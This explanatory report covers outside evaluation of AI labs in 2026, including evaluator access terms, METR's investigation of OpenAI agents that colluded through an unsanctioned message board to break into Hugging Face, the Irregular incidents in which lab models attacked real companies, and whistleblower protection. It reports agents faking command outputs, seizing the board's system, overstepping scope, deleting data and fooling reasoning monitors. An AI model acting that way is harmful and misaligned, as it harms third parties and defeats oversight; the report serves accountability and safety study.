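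Confidential information includes the terms of the contract, unreleased models and everything those models produce. A model counts as unreleased if OpenAI hasn't released that version or snapshot by the proposed publication date. Suppose an evaluator finds that an early checkpoint lies to users, and OpenAI fixes the problem before launch. Even though the public can use the final model, the checkpoint is still unreleased, so on a plain reading the evaluator needs permission to describe the checkpoint's behavior. In one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

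OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and some decline.

The arrangements below differ widely in what the outsiders could see. Details of the British government's work come from BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of an OpenAI announcement. METR describes its own exercise with several labs in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Apollo's terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from the longer quotations in Mowshowitz's newsletter post, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

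| Evaluator | What it could see | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Biology experts for OpenAI, 2025 | A version of the model that answers any request, even a harmful one | OpenAI reported the exercise in its system cards |
| UK AI Security Institute at OpenAI, from May 2025 | Special configurations of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, non-public testing resources, roughly weekly meetings | OpenAI described the work in its own announcement |
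| METR at several labs, early 2026 | Each lab's most capable internal models, their raw reasoning, and non-public facts about how the lab used and monitored AI | METR wrote a public report, and the labs approved which non-public facts it could include |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and some researchers | Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may request redactions |

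Evaluators don't always need more access. OpenAI asked the biologists to invent their own scenarios and score how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice, which they could do without seeing any training data. Apollo wants to know whether training rewarded models for working against their developer, so it has to look at the training.

The British institute's deeper access helped its testers find weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers tried again. Some of the failures they found would have been harder for an outside attacker to reproduce, but these could still matter because attackers have much longer to look.

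### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a hacking test coordinated through an unsanctioned message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives an unusually full account of what they could and couldn't check.

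On 29 July, OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, their instructions, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI had requested the last one. The researchers were to spend two days at OpenAI, but it invited them back twice, for six days in total.

They eventually read, or had software read, about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

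At first, OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues only about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more that it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They received the full record of the message board late on the last day of the first visit. To check how much was missing, they took 100 random messages from the board and found that 15 concerned the attack. They could trace only three of the 15 to an agent whose transcript they had. This suggested that they were missing most of the activity, but the sample was too small for a good estimate, since three out of 15 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the check with around 300 messages and put the share at roughly 30%.

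OpenAI then searched for every agent that had used the board during the incident and supplied 1,196 transcripts. With these, the researchers estimated they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Without the second and third visits, they would have had to base their conclusions on OpenAI's selection, which left out most of what happened. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was trying to mislead them, since it was still working out what had happened. But an evaluator can't assume the lab knows where all the relevant evidence is.

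There was still a lot they couldn't check:

- They couldn't question the main model in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset.
- They couldn't rule out that agents had altered the records. At least 7% of the transcripts contained commands whose results agents had faked as an experiment, though the researchers found these easy to spot. Agents had also gained control of the system that held the message board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it.
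- They couldn't read everything. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a short piece of text), so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

The last of these is awkward because GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. A model from another company might have been more independent, although OpenAI would have had to share its transcripts outside the company or bring that model in-house.

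The researchers didn't examine whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work, because these questions were outside the agreed scope. METR had argued that an investigation should cover all three. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expected a full inquiry to take weeks or months, and saw value in a narrower one that established basic facts sooner. The August report is good evidence about what the agents did, but it gives the public little basis for judging whether they would do it again.

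OpenAI could redact any non-public information, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The researchers' private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations, so the researchers had to paraphrase or cut the rest. The researchers could state publicly whether OpenAI had removed anything important without acknowledgement, and they wrote that it hadn't. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. OpenAI also published its own account, which the researchers didn't see beforehand or verify.

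Wijk and colleagues took no payment, though they used around $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also felt pressure not to be too harsh, because labs might then not invite anyone in after the next serious incident, and they wrote that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions and thought the exercise set an excellent precedent. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* was less impressed, but blamed OpenAI rather than the researchers. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

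### Who chooses and pays the tester

A lab usually chooses its evaluators, decides what they can see and often pays them. OpenAI's rule that payment never depends on the findings removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But an evaluator that embarrasses a lab may still lose the next contract, and one that accepts no money can lose access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

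There is good evidence from another industry that this matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the factory. Rechecking whether a model deceives its developer is also much harder than remeasuring smoke from a chimney.

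One response is to let researchers test models without the lab's permission. Labs' terms of service often forbid the kind of probing that finds safety failures, and a researcher who tries it may lose their account or face a lawsuit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that labs promise not to sue people who test their products in good faith and disclose problems responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts for doing so (a technical safe harbour). The lab would then no longer decide who may test its model or what they may publish. But these researchers see only what a customer sees. They couldn't have investigated the Hugging Face attack, because the evidence was inside OpenAI.

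Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, so a lab can't threaten its budget. The institute can also handle information about weapons that a lab might hesitate to give a small nonprofit. But it relies on labs to cooperate, and a government that wants AI companies to invest in the country may not want a public quarrel with one.

Legislators can also make audits compulsory, the approach Illinois's SB 315 takes, so that a lab can't avoid scrutiny by declining to invite an auditor. But requiring an audit doesn't make the auditor independent. Gujarat's factories also had to have audits, and the system failed because the factories picked the auditors. The law also has to settle who appoints the auditor, which records the auditor can demand and how much the public can read.

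### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the lab with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent evaluation but doesn't specify how the evaluation should work.

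More than 200 researchers signed a letter with their own conditions, including independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators take a lab's specific safety claims and try to prove or disprove them. It warned that evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if labs ignored the evaluators' findings.

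The labs offered less in negotiations than they had promised. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both labs were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by 8 October. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only the ability to redact confidential information, not approval over full reports.

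#### Anthropic

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. It was an odd choice for a programme meant to establish independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. The evaluators' letter had specifically argued against other significant commercial ties. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fee, but it presumably wants to keep the partnership.

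On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and talking to Hugging Face. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* put METR's team at six people and thought this far too few, since large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people can investigate a few important questions well, but they can't vouch for material they haven't had time to read.

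In early November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own model development. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that METR's findings raised concern about how close labs are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and that some people called for regulation. The public could therefore read important findings about Anthropic within weeks of the announcement, though it isn't clear from NPR's account how much the assessment depended on the new access.

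#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four organisations:

- *Apollo Research* has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to subvert their developer's control, and ask whether OpenAI would notice.
- *METR* will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors missed. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access. It also has a preliminary agreement to test the monitors.
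- *Transluce*, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
- *Goodfire* will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

The first three look much more like outside scrutiny than the fourth. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles ordinary contract work. Such work can still make models safer, but it isn't a check on OpenAI.

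Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce's staff can use a handful of models from early December, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read raw reasoning and many past transcripts. OpenAI must approve the staff. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings. Transluce can ask for more access at any time, and it will publish a record of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

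However, Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious gap, because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal. If Transluce found similar behaviour in a model OpenAI was using internally, it could tell the board's committee but not the public.

Apollo's terms also restrict conversations. OpenAI approves a list of employees whom Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. If it didn't find the gap and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could disclose only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's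 conclusions.

The confirmation rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be wrong and evaluators shouldn't report rumours as findings. Requiring evaluators to involve OpenAI is harder to defend, because an employee with a worrying story may not share it if the company will hear about the conversation beforehand.

Critics quickly concluded that OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral critic, but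 Transluce itself describes its arrangement as "not comparable" to employee-like access.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Its announcement linked the programme to the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement didn't mention Altman's much stronger pledge, and took this as a possible sign of retreat. He still welcomed the pilot because OpenAI did it voluntarily and the evaluators are credible.

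In 2025, OpenAI's contracts made even their own terms confidential. Apollo and Transluce can now tell the public what they weren't allowed to see. OpenAI therefore has more to lose by refusing access, but disclosing a refusal doesn't replace the missing evidence. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but they haven't settled the details.

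## The 2026 Irregular incidents: a misunderstanding about internet access

An evaluator who tests a model without its safeguards relies on the test environment to isolate the model. In 2026, some test environments at Irregular, a company that runs hacking tests for AI labs, were connected to the internet when they shouldn't have been. During these tests, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real companies' systems.

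Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is based in Tel Aviv. It raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to ComplexDiscovery. The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model plays an attacker in a fictional scenario and has to find a piece of secret information on another machine. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours.

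### What each party believed

Anthropic has given the most detailed account. Its prompts told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines in Irregular's environment did have access. Anthropic says neither company knew this until July. The prompts also didn't say which systems the model was allowed to attack, perhaps because a sealed network would have contained only permitted targets.

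Anthropic calls the cause a misunderstanding in one passage and a misconfiguration in another, and these need different remedies. If Irregular's engineers thought the test needed internet access and Anthropic thought it didn't, a written specification would have revealed the disagreement. If both companies wanted a sealed network and someone set it up wrongly, only a technical check would have helped.

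Irregular says internet access was available unintentionally, which mostly points to a setup mistake. But it also says controlled access is sometimes critical for a realistic test, and the first lesson it lists is to document each test's setup and assumptions more clearly with its customers. In November its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the tests had run without configured isolation controls and that Irregular fixed the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Neither company has published what it told the other about the network beforehand, which would probably settle the question.

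### Six runs out of 141,006

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic began searching its own test records for anything similar on 23 July, and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day after finding signs that a model might have reached the internet. By 24 July it had identified three incidents. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, but was still trying to reach one of the organisations when it published its account on 30 July.

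Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs. The three incidents involved six of them, the earliest in April:

- *Opus 4.7* was supposed to attack an invented company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs, it had trouble reaching the invented company and attacked the real one. It got into a database with several hundred rows of live data and, as Anthropic added in September, deleted records.
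- *Mythos 5* published a harmful software package that 15 real systems ran. It then got into a security company's systems.
- *An internal research model* couldn't reach its target, searched thousands of outside systems for another and broke into one company's application.

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

Spot checks are a poor way to find failures this rare. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six, and a 95% chance would have required reviewing about 55,000. The open connection was much easier to find, because it was presumably there whether or not a model used it.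 Someone could have checked for it by trying to load an outside web page from one of the machines.

### How the public found out

OpenAI published its account on 4 August. Irregular had told the company on 29 July that its models had reached the internet during a test that was supposed to be isolated. Here too, the model had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, and it attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target.

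Meta followed on 5 August and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, as Pardesi and Dey report in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Irregular told them that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Two days later, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that an Irregular spokesperson had declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients. Irregular was still investigating, so it may not have known the full answer.

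On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which brought its total to seven runs. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, three months before the case Anthropic had thought was the earliest. The July search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside its cyber tests, and found no other case as serious.

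Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular then said all four labs' breaches were part of the same issue and that it had told the relevant developers in late July.

| Lab | When the incidents happened | How the lab learned of them | When it told the public |
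|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January, and from April | Its own reviews, in July and August | 30 July and 9 September |
| OpenAI | Not given | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Not given | Irregular, in late July by its own account | 5 August |
| Google | May | Irregular, in late July by its own account | 18 September |

It isn't entirely clear who told whom first. Constantin's article says Irregular told all four labs, but Anthropic says it found the incidents itself and notified Irregular. Irregular's post fits Anthropic's version better, since it says Irregular took steps to contain the issue after working on it with a customer. Most likely, Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told the other three labs over the next few days. Neither Meta nor Google appears to have given a date.

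If that is right, Anthropic waited three days, including a weekend, between identifying the incidents and warning the company whose machines were involved. It had already stopped its own tests, but other labs' models could have been running in the same environment. Nothing public indicates that any of them did harm in those three days.

Irregular's August post is harder to reconcile with what came later. Before Google had confirmed anything, the company wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", which suggested that no other lab had anything to disclose. If Google was among the developers that Irregular had told in July, the wording was misleading. Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, but it could have withheld Google's name without writing "all". Further down in the post, Irregular also wrote that the timing had allowed only "some of the relevant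 parties" to finish their disclosures.

The companies also disagree about how many problems there were. Irregular says the issue came from a single evaluation scenario and that the disclosures were "not materially separate incidents". But Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that sharing a root cause does not make several incidents one. The Record also noted that Irregular gave no total and used words like "several" and "a handful".

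### Supplier, lab or model

Irregular is responsible for the open connection and for giving its fictional company a real website's name. It attributed the name to human oversight, said the real site wasn't widely known, and noted that new websites appear all the time. Woodward pointed out that these are different explanations. Irregular proposed, among other remedies, checking the names again before each run, but that would help only if the website had appeared after Irregular designed the test.

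Constantin treats the affair as a problem of managing a supplier, since one faulty environment explains what had looked like four labs losing control of four models. But managing suppliers is the lab's job, and Anthropic told the model it had no internet access without making sure this was true. Anthropic admits it relied largely on the environment's configuration. It also says its company-wide effort to improve security that spring missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". None of the four labs is known to have checked the connection before its tests, which suggests that trusting the supplier was common practice.

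In the January incident, Anthropic's own software failed too. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the model accidentally made its target unreachable, then tried to abort the task because it had become impossible. The abort command didn't work because Anthropic had misconfigured the software that ran the test, and the model went on to break into outside systems.

Anthropic changed its mind about the models' behaviour. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an *alignment* failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developer intends. In September it wrote that it shouldn't have made strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed. It now faults the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and for continuing to pursue the task even when this could cause harm.

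The new assessment rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through an incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed separate copies of the model the same outputs one at a time, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

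The internal research model had stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real, and in July Anthropic presented this as encouraging. On most reruns, however, the model continued the attack. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. A sentence about authorisation in the original prompt might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but would probably have done less to stop Mythos 5.

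Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These rates may not carry over to the real internet, because the models acted only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated.

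Irregular doesn't think the name mix-up shows anything notable about any particular model, because the real website was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken into it. The weak protection explains how the models got in, but not why they kept going after signs that the target was real. Anthropic's September interpretation is more convincing, partly because it reflects worse on Anthropic's own product than the July one did, though it is still a company's assessment of itself.

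Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened on a properly isolated network. Of the three failures, the lab's failure to verify looks the most practical to fix, because a check catches a wrong setting whoever is to blame and works even if the model can't reliably tell a simulation from the real world.

### Checks that could have caught it

In July Anthropic listed several measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely:

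- checking every route to the internet before the tests began
- monitoring the logs while the tests ran
- reviewing transcripts or network logs more thoroughly
- telling the model clearly which systems it could and couldn't attack

Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone leaves a connection open, which would make the claim false.

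Testers also have to confirm that each exercise has a solution. In three of Anthropic's four incidents, the model could not reach its intended target and then looked for another way to finish the task.

Monitoring hacking tests is difficult because the legitimate activity also involves hacking. Irregular says that existing tools flag most of that legitimate activity too, and that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps in. Anthropic tried monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Any connection to an outside address from a supposedly sealed network is still a warning sign, regardless of what the model writes about it.

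The UK AI Security Institute also had an incident that summer. It had deliberately given models internet access so they could download tools, and its prompt named the networks they could attack. But it hadn't explicitly told them how they could use the internet, and some took unauthorised actions outside the test. The evaluation started on 25 July. Security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. At Irregular, incidents from January and April went unnoticed until July or later.

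A lab and a testing company could put the main points in a short written agreement. The version below is the author's illustration, not a document that any of these companies uses:

1. *Network access.* The test machines can connect only to the model. Before each batch of runs, one engineer from each company tries to reach the internet from a test machine, and both record the result.
2. *Scope.* The model may act only on the systems listed here. The prompt repeats the list as an instruction. The tester checks before each batch that no invented name belongs to a real organisation.
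3. *Monitoring.* Software stops a run as soon as the model tries to contact an address that isn't on the list, and alerts a named person at each company.
4. *Stop authority.* Either of those people can halt all runs without asking permission. Neither company penalises a false alarm.
5. *Notice to other clients.* The tester records which setup each run used. If it finds a fault, it tells every client whose runs may have used that setup within 24 hours, without naming the client that found it.

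Recording each run's setup addresses a gap that SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* identifies. A client may learn months later that a test environment was faulty and then need to know whether its own runs used it. Anthropic missed the January incident in its July review partly because it hadn't identified every run that had internet access.

A duty to tell other clients would also help with the problem of confidentiality between a vendor's customers. Irregular would not have had to decide in July what it could tell Google about a fault Anthropic had found. Each lab would have agreed to the rule before knowing whether it would give or receive the warning.

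### METR's review, the white paper and later changes

By 9 September Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents. The investigation runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended by mutual agreement. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic came across the transcripts of the January incident while assembling material for METR, before the review had properly begun.

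METR doesn't appear to have published its findings on the hacking incidents. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that METR's 5 November report, on how AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, is separate from that work. The agreement is with Anthropic, so METR may be unable to establish what happened in the other three labs' tests.

Irregular's white paper on running cyber evaluations safely doesn't seem to have come out either. The company announced it in early August and said in its mid-August post that the paper would cover standards for internet access, but gave no date. Irregular says it has disabled the affected evaluation, expanded manual review of what models do and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. Woodward complained that the post gave outsiders no way to verify such improvements.

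Other organisations have published more specific changes. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed external cyber evaluations under new practices that require testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. The UK institute, AISI, paused its highest-risk tests after its own incident. AISI reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it has tightened its controls on internet access and now monitors evaluations in real time. It resumed most of its work around 1 October.

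In October an open letter with 499 signatures called on labs and testers to disconnect models with hacking abilities from the internet by default. According to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), the signatories, who include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also want an international body to set containment standards.

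Three US agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for training and testing advanced AI agents on 16 October. They advise organisations to allow only listed network connections and to route these through a monitored gateway. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies also tell organisations to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. This is a much safer assumption than the one behind the Irregular tests, where nobody expected a model to find a wrong setting, so one could go unnoticed for months.

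The agencies also ask organisations to report incidents and near-misses to the government and, where appropriate, to share details with the public as early as feasible. An open connection that no model had yet used could count as a near-miss. But The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes no duty to warn a testing company's other clients, so labs would still have to put one in their contracts.

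## Speaking up: confidentiality, retaliation and legal protection

The three US agencies' advice on reporting incidents is written for organisations. An individual worker who notices a problem may have to break a contract to report it, and may lose their income as a result. In 2026 more than 1,000 people in Nairobi faced redundancy after some colleagues described what they had seen in footage from Meta's smart glasses. Nobody has proved that the disclosures were the reason.

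### Meta, Sama and the smart glasses

Meta's Ray-Ban glasses have a camera and an AI assistant, and annotators label some of the footage to train Meta's models to interpret it. Some of these annotators worked for Sama, the outsourcing firm that had earlier labelled toxic text for OpenAI. On 27 February 2026, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta's AI glasses*, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published accounts from these workers, who said they had seen people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, as well as bank card details. One worker quoted by Fortune (2026) didn't think the people in the videos knew, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording".

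The footage came from users who had opted in to sharing data for AI training. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta Cuts Off 1,000 Kenyan Contractors*, Meta says that human review helps it improve its products, that people agree to data processing when they use the glasses, and that it filters recordings before contractors see them, for instance by blurring faces. If the workers' accounts are right, the filters missed a lot. A wearer's consent also doesn't cover a partner or a stranger who walks past.

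A Sama worker whom Arends calls Grace said that Meta had emptied the workers' task queues by about midnight on the day the story appeared. She also described a search for the leakers, with the warning "if we find you, we are going to deal with you". Sims also reports in *Meta contractor fires 1,100 AI trainers* that Sama tightened security while it looked for the whistleblowers, and that employees had to come to work with no tasks to do. These accounts come from workers, and neither Meta nor Sama answered Arends's request for comment.

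On 31 March Kenya's data protection office confirmed that it was investigating the glasses. On 16 April Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees in Nairobi because Meta was ending a major contract. Sama said it had tried to change Meta's mind and save the jobs, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026).

Meta said it had paused the work while it looked into the concerns and had then ended the contract because Sama didn't meet its standards. Sama replied that Meta had never told it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, alleged that Meta was retaliating against workers who had spoken out. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* reports that Meta had not responded to that allegation.

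The contract ended seven weeks after the story, which is consistent with retaliation but also with other explanations. If Meta believed the workers, or thought Sama couldn't keep the recordings private, it would have had good reason to stop sending footage at once. HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract in Kenya amid legal turmoil & privacy scandals* (2026) speculates that Meta may also have wanted to distance itself from the place regulators were looking. If the "standards" that Sama failed to meet were about confidentiality, Meta's explanation and Wambalo's accusation could describe much the same decision.

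A few documents would probably settle this. Meta's notice to Sama might give a reason, and earlier correspondence would show whether Meta had complained about Sama before 27 February. It would also help to know whether other vendors that labelled similar footage kept their contracts, but none of this information is public.

The alleged search for leakers needs separate proof. It was aimed at individuals, whereas the end of the contract affected more than 1,000 people, most of whom had presumably not spoken to the Swedish journalists. Meta could have had an innocent reason for ending the contract even if someone at Sama did threaten workers. Either event could frighten annotators at other vendors into silence, whatever the motive.

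The disclosures reached people who could act on them. Apart from the investigation in Kenya, Britain's data protection regulator also said it was concerned by the reports. In the United States, lawyers filed a federal lawsuit over Meta's privacy claims and later amended it to include bystanders, Fortune (2026) reported in September.

In November, Sama told creditors that it was winding down and blamed lawsuits, according to *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026). The closure makes any future retaliation claim against Sama harder to collect on, since a worker who wins would have to compete with other creditors for whatever money is left.

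### What a contractor risks

The glasses case was about privacy, but a contractor who sees a dangerous model faces much the same choice. They can tell the vendor, the lab, a regulator or a journalist. Telling the vendor rarely breaks an NDA, but the vendor may prefer to keep bad news from its client. The lab can fix the problem, but the contractor may know the lab only by a code name. A regulator can demand documents that neither company would volunteer, but may take months to act. A journalist can publish within days, but going to the press is what an NDA most clearly forbids and the law protects least. Even a careful warning can reveal something the NDA covers.

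Grace's account suggests that people may also stop trusting those who are supposed to help them. Sama offered its workers on-site counselling, but she pointed out that the counsellors had lunch with senior managers.

A contractor can lose work without anyone dismissing them, because a platform can offer a freelancer fewer tasks. Someone who earns $15 an hour and goes from 29 hours a week to 10 loses $285 a week, and would find it very hard to prove why.

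Outsourcing makes this even easier. A lab that dismisses its own employee becomes a party to any dispute about the dismissal. If it instead ends a vendor's contract, the vendor lays off the workers and can truthfully say that the client left. Sama said it was following Section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act, which requires an employer to give notice, choose fairly whom to let go and pay severance. Those rules bind the vendor, and the client doesn't have to explain itself to the workers. The contrast is weaker in the United States, where most employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, but employees there have more legal exceptions than freelancers do.

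The worker may also have trouble finding another job, since only a few vendors in a city may do this kind of work. In 2023 Sama stopped moderating content for Meta, and 260 moderators had to look for new jobs. *Meta Is Being Sued in Kenya, Again* (Elliott, 2023) describes a lawsuit alleging that Meta told Majorel, another outsourcing firm, not to hire the moderators. If the allegation is true, a client can affect people's careers at companies it doesn't own.

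### Whom the laws protect

The EU, California, New York and the US Congress have each approached the problem differently:

| | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive (2019), which has covered the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Employees, the self-employed, former workers, and people who work under contractors, subcontractors and suppliers | Breaches of the AI Act and of many other EU laws, including data protection law | Their own organisation, public authorities and, under conditions, the public |
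| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate |
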